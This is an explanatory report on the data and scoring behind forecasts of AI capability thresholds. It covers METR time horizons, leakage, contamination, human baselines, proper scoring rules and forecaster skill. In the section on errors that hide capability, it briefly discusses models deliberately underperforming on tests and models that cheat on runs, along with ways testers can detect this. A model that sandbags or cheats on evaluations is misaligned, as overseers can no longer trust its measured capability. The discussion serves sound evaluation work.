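Newsroom America describes the human times for the added tasks as estimates. Estimates are hard to avoid because timing a week-long task means paying several experts for a week each. The 27-hour horizon may therefore depend more on estimated human times than the early, short horizons did.

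The update includes robustness checks and appendices on difficulty estimation, human baselines and diagnostics for the time horizon. Anyone comparing the 27-hour figure with a threshold should first check how much it changes with a different curve, with private tasks only and with a correction for errors in human times, since those changes lowered Opus 4.6's figure the most. They should also check how much harder the longer tasks are for AI, because Nguyen and Fithian warned in October that difficulty for AI may not rise with human time on new, longer tasks as it did on the old ones. If week-long tasks turn out to be barely harder for AI than day-long ones, measured horizons will rise sharply without much change in ability.

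METR also added tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score. Still, a forecaster whose threshold concerns automating AI research should not rely on the 27 hours alone, because researchers also have to decide which questions are worth pursuing.

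### Leakage, contamination and selective reporting

A score can have a correct error bar and still be wrong. One common fault is leakage, where information about the test answers gets into the data used to build a model. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, surveyed the literature and found leakage affecting 294 papers across 17 fields. They also rechecked studies that predict civil wars, in which complex machine-learning models had appeared far better than older statistical methods. In one study, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors in these studies, the complex models were not substantively better than logistic regression.

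Their list later grew to more than 600 papers in 30 fields, and in 2024 they and other researchers published REFORMS, a checklist of 32 questions for such studies. Leakage makes scores too high, and therefore forecasts too early. The statistics behind forecasts need the same precaution. When METR compares curves, it leaves out a whole family of tasks at a time and predicts the model's results on that family. If it left out single tasks, closely related ones would remain in the data and reveal part of the answer.

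Contamination occurs when a language model's training data includes the test questions or text close to them. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da, Lee and colleagues (2024) commissioned about 1,200 new problems to match GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Models that were more likely to reproduce the original problems word for word tended to show larger drops. But many models, especially the strongest, showed little sign of contamination. Contamination usually makes the forecast date too early, and its effect on a trend depends on whether newer models were trained on more of the test than older ones.

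Comparing results on public and private tasks can help check whether a model has memorised answers, although the results can be ambiguous. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Leaving them out changed most models' 50% horizons by 5% to 10%, but lowered Opus 4.6's by 40%. Almost all of that drop came from public machine-learning tasks. Opus 4.5 had never succeeded on one of them, for example, while Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 was also strong on similar optimisation tasks elsewhere. METR concluded that the drop reflected the large influence of a few tasks. Because that explanation is plausible, the drop alone can't show whether the model memorised anything.

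Selective reporting can inflate scores even if every test is clean. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million comparisons covering 243 models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Developers could choose which results to publish, and the study found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data, while the developers of 83 open-weight models had together received about 30%. In an experiment, training on more Arena data roughly doubled a model's win rate on a related test. The site's operators disputed the analysis.

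Choosing the highest-scoring variant can by itself inflate a score substantially. If a developer tests 27 equally good variants and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high. Retesting the chosen variant with new votes removes that bias, but not any benefit from tuning the model to the website's users.

Forecasters can introduce the same bias themselves when they follow only the best result so far. If five equally capable models are measured with independent errors, and each 95% interval runs from half the estimate to twice the estimate, the longest measured horizon will on average be about 1.5 times too long. The real bias should be smaller, because models tested on the same tasks share many errors. A forecaster can reduce it further by fitting the trend to several leading models at each date.

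### Whether the test measures the right thing

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability that its users think it measures. For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. According to the summary of the results in *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), 53.4% of the benchmarks came with some evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models. These percentages measure what researchers reported, so they can't show how many benchmarks are invalid.

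Weak validity can make a forecast too early or too late. A test with clear instructions and automatic scoring leaves out much of what makes real work hard, so a forecast based on it will be too early if the threshold concerns real work. If a test leaves out a skill that an attacker could use, the forecast will be too late.

Data from inside companies suggest that benchmarks can greatly overstate how well AI does real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimated time horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. But Naam converted the estimates from capability index scores, and the companies' tasks and definitions of success differ from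 METR's, so the gap reflects more than the difference between tests and real work. It is still a good reason for companies to measure performance on their own projects before relying on a benchmark trend.

For time horizons, the time a task takes people should also predict how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian report that it does across METR's suite as a whole, but that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This mostly affects older models, whose horizons fell in that range, but a forecaster who includes them in the trend may expect later tenfold gains to come as easily. Human time predicted AI success poorly when METR tried the method on video understanding, and other researchers found the same on a broad range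 of economically useful tasks. A time-horizon threshold for a field outside software needs its own evidence that human time predicts AI difficulty there.

### Human times and human baselines

A poor human baseline can also distort a result, and calculating a time horizon requires a baseline for every task. METR typically collects about four attempts by software engineers at each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, the times were missing or unusable, often because too few people succeeded, so METR used an expert's estimate instead. METR compared repeated attempts at the same tasks and estimated that 80% of individual times were within about a factor of three of the true length. For expert estimates, the factor was four.

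Because of these errors, the tasks with the longest recorded times include a disproportionate number whose times were too long by chance, so a model that solves them appears to have completed longer work than it has. METR tried to correct for this by adding more random error to the human times, recording how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero error. The correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, but METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

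Leaving out failed attempts causes an error in the opposite direction. Some of the people who gave up would have finished, but only after a long time. Excluding them makes the recorded times too short, which makes the horizons too short as well. This is why counting failed attempts raised the horizons in ErnestScribbler's analysis.

The horizons also depend on which people METR timed. If METR's engineers were faster or slower than the intended group by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, which is about five months of progress at a doubling time of four months. Such a shift would not change the trend's slope, and ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The slope would change if stronger engineers had attempted the harder tasks, because their times on those tasks would be too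 short and recent progress would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

In measurements other than time horizons, a weak comparison group simply makes AI look more capable than it is. If a company reports that its model beats "experts" who were new to the tools or had too little time, readers will conclude too soon that AI has reached expert level.

### Errors that hide capability

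Most faults in benchmarks inflate scores, but errors that lower scores are more dangerous for a safety threshold. The most common of these is probably weak elicitation. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveys techniques that developers can apply after the main training, such as better prompts, tools and scaffolds. Most improved benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would have. They usually cost little compared with the original training. A developer who tests a model without such techniques will get scores well below what a determined user could achieve.

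Testers can calculate the effect of one part of elicitation, the number of attempts. If a model has a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in five is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. The higher figure matters for hacking because attackers can usually tell when they have got in. The formula doesn't work for an average pass rate across tasks, because a model that averages 20% may solve a fifth of the tasks every time and the rest never, as METR's unanimous runs suggest. More attempts wouldn't help such a model, so testers should measure success over several attempts for each task separately.

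Testers also need to find out why a model failed. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, recommends separating safety refusals from real limits on capability. A model that declines to answer a question about a dangerous virus may know the answer, and a user who gets past its safeguards could obtain it. Cheating can also hide ability. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* notes that runs in which a model cheats score zero, even if the model could have solved the task honestly. That score is right for the run but may underestimate what the model can do.

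All these errors make a model look weaker than it is, so the forecast predicts that models will cross the threshold later than it otherwise would. Errors that change over time affect the trend differently. If testers give newer models better tools than they gave older ones, part of the apparent progress comes from the tools. A forecaster can check this by rerunning an older model with the new tools.

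A model deliberately underperforms when it does worse on a test than it could, whether because of its training, its instructions or signs that it is being tested. More runs won't reveal this, because the model may underperform every time, and the standard error will be small even though the score is too low. Testers can look for inconsistent results, such as a model failing easy tasks but solving harder ones that need the same skill. They can also read records of the model's work, or check whether a little further training on the task makes its score jump. None of these checks can prove that a model did its best, and a low score by itself should carry less weight the more capable the model is.

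### One index for many abilities

An index such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* reduces the influence of any one faulty test. But it works best when the abilities it measures rise and fall together, and governance thresholds often concern a single ability, such as hacking.

Zhu tested whether one dimension is enough to describe benchmark scores, using scores published on 6 July 2026 by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm. The main tests covered 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.79. A single dimension accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores. The four benchmarks that represented paid professional work or work with tools did not form a separate group.

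Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. With linear methods, which worked best, three dimensions predicted the work benchmarks better than one, lowering the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055) on scores scaled to a variance of 1. This improvement is small, and three dimensions did worse than one when Zhu used methods based on decision trees. Some of the 96 configurations are the same model at different settings, so, like clustered tasks, they provide less information than 96 separate models would. A single index summarizes these benchmarks fairly well but leaves out some information.

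Benchmark scores are correlated partly because newer models tend to be better at everything. Release dates accounted for about half of the variation in the main dimension, and when Zhu adjusted for them, that dimension's share of the benchmarks' shared variation fell from 74.5% to about 60%. Two abilities that have improved together for years may therefore be less closely linked than their history suggests, and they could stop improving together if developers trained a model mainly for one of them.

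For a specific threshold, the 20.6% of variation outside the main dimension matters a lot. On a typical benchmark in Zhu's data, a model's score will differ from what the index implies by almost half the standard deviation between models. Zhu's benchmarks cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents, following instructions and professional work, so they can't show whether the skills needed for a biological attack follow the same dimension. Epoch AI similarly warns in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* that the faster progress it found may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check.

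The problem of unequal units, which Lewis raises, matters more for some uses of an index than for others. A developer who wants to show that a new model is weaker than one already judged safe needs only a ranking. A developer forecasting a crossing date needs only a steady past trend in the index and an established score that corresponds to the threshold. But a threshold defined as a doubling of the rate of progress, like Anthropic's, does depend on equal units. An index is useful for tracking overall progress and checking other forecasts, but a threshold for one dangerous ability needs a forecast based on tests of that ability.

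### A checklist for the data behind a forecast

These checks start with the test itself, because good statistics can't rescue a test of the wrong thing.

1. Write down the capability that the threshold concerns, and list the parts of it that the test leaves out. If an important part is missing, find another test before going further.
2. Run the model with the tools, attempts and computing budget that a capable user would have, then increase the budget. If the score is still rising, report it as a lower bound.
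3. Read a sample of failed runs, and separate refusals, cheating, broken tasks and signs of deliberate underperformance from real failures.
4. Recalculate the score using only tasks that have never been public.
5. Ask how many variants and settings the developer tried, and obtain all the results. Test the chosen version again on fresh tasks.
6. If the score depends on human performance, find out who took part, how many failed, and how many of the times are estimates. Recalculate the result with the failed attempts included and with a correction for errors in the times.
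7. Calculate the standard error by cluster, and compare models task by task.
8. Count the tasks that the model still fails. If only a few are left, report that the model is above a certain level, and don't give a precise figure.
9. Analyse the same data with at least one other reasonable method, and compare the methods on families of tasks left out of the fit.
10. For each remaining error, record its likely size, its direction and whether it affects old and new models equally. Widen or shift the forecast's prediction interval to match.

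## Scoring forecasts given as probabilities

A scoring rule scores a probability forecast after the outcome is known, using only the stated probabilities and what happened. A regulator can compare forecasters by their average scores over many forecasts if they all answered the same questions.

Some statisticians treat scores as rewards, and so does the standard reference on scoring rules, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005). According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), most recent work treats scores as penalties, so a lower score is better.

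### Why a score should be proper

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. It is strictly proper if stating any other probabilities gives them a worse expected score.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster believes that a crossing has probability *p* but states *q*. The expected penalty is:

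*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Only the first term on the right depends on *q*, and it is zero only when *q* = *p*, so the Brier score is strictly proper. Someone who believes 30% and states 10% adds 0.04 to their expected penalty. Even an honest forecaster incurs the other term, *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest for events with a probability near 50%, so it is hard to compare forecasters who answered different questions. Gneiting and Raftery sum the squared differences for both "yes" and "no", which doubles the score, so readers should check which version a published figure uses.

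Absolute error looks just as reasonable but is improper. Its expected value is:

*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q* = *p* + (1 − 2*p*)*q*

The expected penalty is linear in *q*, so a forecaster minimizes it by reporting 0 if *p* is below 50% and 1 if it is above. A forecaster who believes the probability is 30% expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 30% and 0.30 for reporting 0. A company scored this way would do best to report no chance of a crossing that it thought was 30% likely.

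Scoring forecasters on the probability they placed close to the outcome can reward overconfidence. Gneiting and Raftery tested this kind of score on 16,015 forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest. The forecasts were already overconfident, with typical errors about 1.55 times as large as their spread implied. The researchers multiplied the spread by different factors to see which gave the best average score. The best factor was between 1.6 and 2.4 under four proper scores, but 0.02, a claim of near certainty, under a score that counted the probability within one millibar of the outcome. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) report in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that a US flu forecasting contest used a similar score until its 2018/2019 edition.

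### Scoring a rare crossing

The logarithmic score, −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, is also strictly proper. The expected penalty is −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*), and its slope, −*p*/*q* + (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), is zero only at *q* = *p*. The two scores differ most on events the forecaster considered very unlikely.

| Stated chance of a crossing | Brier, if it happens | Logarithmic, if it happens | Brier, if it doesn't | Logarithmic, if it doesn't |
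|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.810 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 4.61 | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| 0% | 1 | Infinite | 0 | 0 |

If a threshold is crossed after one forecaster gave the crossing a 1% chance and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier penalties are nearly the same (0.98 and 0.998), but their logarithmic penalties are 4.61 and 6.91. Over many forecasts where the true chance is 1%, always forecasting 0.1% gives an expected Brier score only 0.8% worse than forecasting 1%, but an expected logarithmic score 25% worse.

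The drawback is that a single crossing that a forecaster had called impossible permanently ruins their record. The flu contest dealt with this by capping the penalty at 10, but Bracher and colleagues point out that the capped score is no longer proper. The cap corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so a forecaster can cut any smaller probability to zero and move it to a more likely outcome without risking a larger penalty. A judge could instead refuse to accept probabilities below, say, 0.1%. Forecasters whose beliefs lie within the permitted range would then still get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

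The choice between the scores can also depend on who will use the forecast. Suppose a company tightens security whenever the forecast chance of a crossing, *q*, exceeds *c*. Its loss is *c* if it tightens security and no crossing happens, and 1 − *c* if it does nothing and a crossing happens. Averaging this loss over every *c* from 0 to 1 gives (1 − *q*)²/2 if the crossing happens and *q*²/2 if it doesn't, which is half the Brier score. The Brier score therefore gives equal weight to users who would act at 2%, 50% or 98%. Gneiting and Raftery show that the logarithmic score corresponds to a weight of 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), which is much larger near 0 and 1. The logarithmic score is therefore the better match for a catastrophic capability, where a company should act on a small probability.

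The choice of score also matters when developers use it to train AI forecasters. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the same language model on about 7,000 questions about news events, separately with each of five strictly proper scores, and tested each version on 965 other questions. The average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies was 11.0 percentage points before training, 4.3 after training with the logarithmic score, and 9.5 after training with a score that concentrated its weight near 50%. Training with the Brier score gave a slightly better Brier score (0.1648) than training with the logarithmic score (0.1653). The main comparison used one training run per score, so only the large differences provide much evidence that one score works better than another.

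### Scoring quantiles and intervals

Forecasts of a quantity, such as next year's longest time horizon, often come as quantiles. The 80th percentile is the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome has an 80% chance of staying below. The pinball loss scores one quantile at a time. If the forecaster puts the quantile at level τ at *r*, and the outcome is *y*, the loss is:

- τ(*y* − *r*) if the outcome is at or above *r*
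- (1 − τ)(*r* − *y*) if the outcome is below *r*

An 80th percentile that turns out too low is therefore penalized four times as heavily per hour as one that turns out too high. Raising *r* by a small amount changes the expected loss by that amount times P(*y* < *r*) − τ, so forecasters minimize their expected loss by honestly reporting the value they think the outcome has probability τ of falling below.

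Cotra's January forecast for the end of 2026 had quantiles of 15, 24 and roughly 40 hours. The table shows its scores for two possible outcomes.

| Quantile | Loss if the outcome is 27 hours | Loss if the outcome is 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20th: 15 hours | 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 | 0.2 × 85 = 17 |
| 50th: 24 hours | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 0.5 × 76 = 38 |
| 80th: 40 hours | 0.2 × 13 = 2.6 | 0.8 × 60 = 48 |
| Sum | 6.5 | 103 |

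The interval score does the same for a prediction interval. It equals the width of the interval if the outcome falls inside. If the outcome falls outside, the score also includes 2/α times the distance to the nearer end, where α is the probability the forecaster gave to outcomes outside the interval. The range from 15 to 40 hours is a 60% interval, so α is 0.4 and each hour outside it adds 5 to the score. An outcome of 27 hours scores 25, which is the width alone. An outcome of 100 hours scores 25 + 5 × 60 = 325. An interval of 1 to 1,000 hours will almost always contain the outcome, but it will then score 999.

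Gneiting and Raftery show that intervals can contain the outcome as often as they should, and be narrower than others that do, yet still be worse. They simulated 100,000 forecasts of a process whose variability changes over time and compared several kinds of 95% interval. Intervals based on the true probabilities contained the outcome 95.0% of the time and had an average width of 4.00. A rival method also achieved 95.0%, with an average width of 3.79, but it did so by shrinking its intervals to a point exactly when the outcome was most uncertain. Its interval score was worse, at 10.64 against 9.55.

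### Hours or doublings

For time horizons, a judge can take base-2 logarithms of the forecast and the outcome before scoring, so that one unit of error is one doubling.

| Outcome | Pinball sum, hours | Pinball sum, doublings | Interval score, hours | Interval score, doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours | 6.5 | 0.37 | 25 | 1.42 |
| 100 hours | 103 | 2.63 | 325 | 8.02 |

Forecasters should state the same quantiles whether losses are measured in hours or doublings, because the value with an 80% chance of exceeding the outcome is the same on either scale. But the scale can change which forecaster scores better. Suppose a rival had forecast 40, 80 and 160 hours, and the outcome was 50 hours. In hours, Cotra would have the lower total pinball loss, at 28 to the rival's 39. In doublings, the rival would have the lower total, at 0.74 to Cotra's 1.13.

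This happens because scores in hours penalise a forecast that is too low less than one that is too high by the same factor. If the outcome is 48 hours, a median of 24 misses by 24 hours and a median of 96 misses by 48, although each is one doubling away. This is the wrong way round for a safety threshold, because a forecast that is too low gives people too little time to prepare. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) make the same argument about epidemics in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*. They show that the error on a logarithmic scale is the error in the average growth rate multiplied by the length of the forecast. A forecaster who is one doubling too low after a year has underestimated growth by one doubling a year, whether the horizon started at one hour or 50.

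If errors were measured in hours, the latest forecasts would also dominate any average over several years, because the numbers have grown. Bosse and colleagues rescored forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub on a logarithmic scale and found that the models' rankings changed. The rescoring penalized models more for missing the start of an upswing and less for missing a downturn after a peak. Someone whose losses from forecast errors rise in proportion to hours might still prefer hours, but doublings are the better default for time horizons. Whoever runs the comparison should fix the scale before the outcome is known. The logarithmic score avoids the need to choose a scale, because the difference between two forecasters' scores is the same on every scale.

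### Scoring every threshold at once

A full predictive distribution implies a probability for every possible threshold. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the sum of the Brier scores at all of them:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − 1{*y* ≤ *z*})² d*z*

Here *F*(*z*) is the stated probability that the outcome *y* will be at most *z*, and 1{*y* ≤ *z*} is 1 if *y* is at most *z* and 0 otherwise. A forecaster with quantiles like Cotra's might give the probabilities in the table. The thresholds are one doubling apart, so the sum approximates the CRPS in doublings.

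| Threshold | Stated chance of a longer horizon | Brier score if the outcome is 27 hours | Brier score if the outcome is 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 75% | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 32 hours | 35% | 0.1225 | 0.4225 |
| 64 hours | 10% | 0.0100 | 0.8100 |
| 128 hours | 3% | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| Sum | | 0.196 | 1.296 |

The CRPS has the same unit as the outcome. If a forecaster gives only a single number, the CRPS is the distance between that number and the outcome, so a judge can compare that forecaster with others who give full distributions. Twice the average pinball loss approximates the CRPS, more closely with more quantiles. With only three quantiles, Cotra's forecast would score about 4.3 hours for an outcome of 27 hours and 68.7 hours for an outcome of 100 hours. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts for the United States, asked for 23 quantiles.

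The CRPS and the logarithmic score are both proper, but they can rank forecasts differently when both miss badly. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of hospital beds needed on a certain day, one with a mean of 60 and a wide spread, the other with a mean of 80 and a narrower spread. The outcome is 190. The forecast centred on 60 gets a slightly better logarithmic score, because its wider spread left more probability at exactly 190. The forecast centred on 80 does better on their approximation to the CRPS, where lower is better, scoring 88.9 against 105.3 in the corrected figures (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022, *Correction*). A hospital that prepared for the 95th percentile would have had 128 beds with the forecast centred on 80 and 118 with the other, so the closer forecast was more useful for planning. The logarithmic score would suit a company worried mainly about forecasters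 who give almost no probability to something that then happens.

### Crossing dates that have not arrived

A forecast of when a model will cross a threshold may take years to resolve. The forecaster in the earlier example gave 10% to a crossing before July 2027, 40% to the second half of 2027, 40% to 2028, and 10% to later or never. If no model has crossed by the end of 2027, the crossing date is still unknown, but the forecast can already be partly wrong. Statisticians call such an observation censored, because they know only that the event comes after a certain point, if at all.

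The judge can score the total probability that the forecaster gave to everything still possible. Here it is 50%, so the logarithmic penalty is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. A bolder forecaster who gave 50% to the first half of 2027 and 40% to the second would have left only 10% for everything else, for a penalty of 2.30. The score stays proper if the judge sets the review date in advance, because the possible results are then "first half", "second half" and "not yet", and the logarithmic score is proper for any such list. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes a general version for continuous quantities, the censored likelihood score.

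The CRPS also works if the judge adds up the Brier scores only for dates up to the review. With two checkpoints, at the end of June and December 2027, the cautious forecaster gets 0.1² + 0.5² = 0.26 and the bolder one gets 0.5² + 0.9² = 1.06. This version can also be used when a forecast gives some probability to "never", which has no date.

The same approach works for other incomplete observations. If a test can show only that a horizon is above 16 hours, a forecaster who gave that outcome a 75% probability scores −ln 0.75, or 0.29. If a model failed a test in March and its successor passed in June, the judge scores the total probability the forecaster gave to the period between the two tests. That would suit a case like Astra's, where nobody knows when in training the capability appeared.

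Leaving out unresolved forecasts until a crossing happens would seriously bias the scores, because only early crossings would enter the record and forecasters who always expect early crossings would look best. Treating the review date as the crossing date would wrongly penalise people who correctly expected a later crossing. If a company could close its forecasts whenever a crossing looked imminent, it would record "not yet" just before the answer changed, which would inflate the scores of forecasters who expected late crossings.

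### The forecaster's dilemma

Judging forecasters only on the occasions when an extreme event happened rewards exaggeration. Lerch and colleagues call this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

Suppose 20 capability thresholds each have a 10% chance of being crossed this year, and two are crossed. An honest forecaster gave each threshold 10%, and an alarmist gave each 90%. On the two crossed thresholds alone, the honest forecaster's Brier score is 0.81 and the alarmist's is 0.01, where lower is better. Over all 20, the honest forecaster scores 0.09 and the alarmist 0.73. Scoring only the 18 uncrossed thresholds would instead favor forecasts that are too low, and a forecaster who always said 0% would get a perfect score.

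An exaggerated forecast can score better than the best possible forecast when only extreme outcomes are counted. In a simulation by Lerch and colleagues, outcomes varied around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect forecaster knew everything that was predictable about each outcome, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to each of the perfect forecaster's predictions. Over 10,000 cases, the average error was 0.64 for the perfect forecaster and 2.51 for the extremist. On the largest 5% of outcomes, it was 1.35 for the perfect forecaster and 1.16 for the extremist. The perfect forecaster did worse on these outcomes because they were partly due to luck, which no forecaster can predict.

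The effect also appears in real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four economic models on US inflation from 1985 to 2011. When they kept only the quarters with the highest inflation, about a tenth of the total, the model that had been best overall fell behind simpler ones. All four models appeared to predict inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter, which makes little sense.

The consequences for forecasters can be severe. An Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter in 2012 over the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later. Forecasters who fear a similar conviction have a strong incentive to overstate the danger.

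The remedy is to score all the forecasts, including those for events that never happened. A regulator that wants to look at a subset should choose it by what the forecasters predicted. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, explains why with supermarket sales. Any item that sold zero units had a forecast above zero, so a reviewer who looks only at those items will conclude that the forecasts were too high, even if they were as good as possible. Among all items with a forecast of about ten sales, however, average sales should be about ten. For AI, this means collecting every case where a forecaster gave about a 10% chance that a threshold would be crossed, and checking whether about a tenth of those crossings happened.

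The dilemma is worst when events are hard to predict. In the simulations, the perfect forecaster scored best even on extreme outcomes once the role of chance was small enough. Forecasts of AI capabilities a year or more ahead have missed widely, so the dilemma is likely to apply when people review them after a surprise.

### Giving more weight to the threshold that matters

A regulator may still care more about some errors than others. If a policy requires safeguards at a horizon of 64 hours, it matters little whether a forecaster can distinguish 2 hours from 3. The obvious solution, multiplying the score when the important event happens, makes the score improper. If missed crossings count ten times as much, a forecaster who believes *p* minimises 10*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², and the best statement is:

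*q* = 10*p*/(10*p* + 1 − *p*)

The regulator would have taught forecasters who believe a crossing has a 10% chance to report 53%, which makes a crossing they consider unlikely appear more likely than not.

The weights should go on the thresholds instead, and the regulator should set them before anyone knows the outcome. The threshold-weighted CRPS gives each Brier score in the sum its own weight. With a weight of 1 on the 32-, 64- and 128-hour rows of the table above and 0 on the 16-hour row, the forecast scores 0.133 if the outcome is 27 hours and 1.233 if it is 100. Because the weights don't depend on the outcome, a forecaster can't gain by exaggerating. For a yes/no forecast, the regulator can use a proper score that gives more weight to users who act at low probabilities. Turtel and colleagues used a score of this kind as one of their five for training.

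In simulations by Lerch and colleagues, these weighted scores were often no better than unweighted ones at identifying the better forecast. When no outcome reached the heavily weighted region, they favoured the forecast that gave that region the least probability. Most AI thresholds are in that position before the first crossing. If no horizon passes 128 hours, a forecaster who gave that a 0% chance will always beat one who gave it 3%, and the scores can't show who was closer to the truth. A regulator should therefore publish the unweighted score as well, and treat a good weighted score with no crossings as very weak evidence.

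### A score that reversed the verdict

Merrill, Lee and Karger found in *Is Capability a Liability?* (May 2026) that the choice of score can decide whether more capable AI models appear to be better or worse forecasters. They gave language models reports on simulated worlds from Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations grow, fight and sometimes collapse. The models gave five quantiles for each forecast of quantities such as a civilisation's treasury or territory at seven dates, and answered yes/no questions about the same worlds. The researchers then compared each model's accuracy with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

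On the yes/no questions, more capable models had better Brier scores, with a rank correlation of 0.45 between capability and accuracy. For forecasts of quantities, the correlation under the CRPS was 0.67 at the shortest horizon but −0.42 at the longest (95% interval −0.72 to −0.02). To rule out differences between the questions as the cause, the researchers converted the quantile forecasts into yes/no forecasts of whether each quantity would exceed its median outcome. For the four quantities that often declined, the same forecasts gave a correlation of 0.50 under the Brier score and −0.51 under the CRPS.

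The cause was that more capable models detected growth and set their 90th percentiles much higher, while their 10th percentiles hardly moved. The higher 90th percentiles were partly an improvement, because on average only 61% of outcomes fell below the models' 90th percentiles at the longest horizon, and the more capable models came closer to the correct 90%. But when growth stopped, their high estimates were very far above the outcome. The CRPS counts that distance, while a single yes/no question counts only which side of the threshold the outcome fell on.

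The reversal also appeared in forecasts of 1,339 measles seasons in US states between 1928 and 1962, which the researchers had not selected for dramatic collapses. At 16 weeks ahead, the correlation was −0.40 under the CRPS but positive under the Brier score at all nine thresholds they tried, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of outcomes. The extra penalty therefore probably came mostly from thresholds above almost all observed outcomes. The reversal did not appear for influenza or for artificial series that grew in a straight line before crashing, so it seems to require rapid growth followed by a break.

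The scale probably contributes to the reversal too. Merrill and colleagues calculated the CRPS on the natural scale, which penalizes overestimates of exponential growth especially heavily. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6's median forecasts of Brazilian prices were about seven million times too high. Measured in doublings, that error is about 23, which is still terrible but could not dominate a model's overall score in the same way. Scoring in doublings might shrink or remove the reversal.

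Time horizons have also grown exponentially, and their growth could slow. A company that uses AI models to forecast them shouldn't choose a model on its yes/no record alone if it plans to rely on the whole range of the forecast. If its policy depends on a single threshold, the Brier or logarithmic score at that threshold is more relevant, even for a model whose upper quantiles are far too high. Publishing the full forecasts lets others score them differently.

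## Testing calibration and skill

A forecaster can get a high score simply because the questions are easy. The best-known example dates from the spring of 1884, when Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast tornadoes for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States, usually twice a day. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results:

| | Tornado | No tornado |
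|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. G. K. Gilbert replied that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time.

The same can happen with AI thresholds. Suppose a forecaster states every month, for each of 40 thresholds, whether a model will cross it that month. If models cross four of them during the year, a forecaster who always says "no" will be right 476 times out of 480, or 99.2% of the time. That forecaster will also have missed all four crossings, which is when a regulator most needed a warning.

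### Skill over a reference forecast

Gilbert compared Finley with a reference forecast, a simple forecast that anyone could make. Skill is the improvement over the reference, as a share of the largest improvement possible. The World Meteorological Organization's Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research gives the formula:

Skill = (score − reference score)/(perfect score − reference score)

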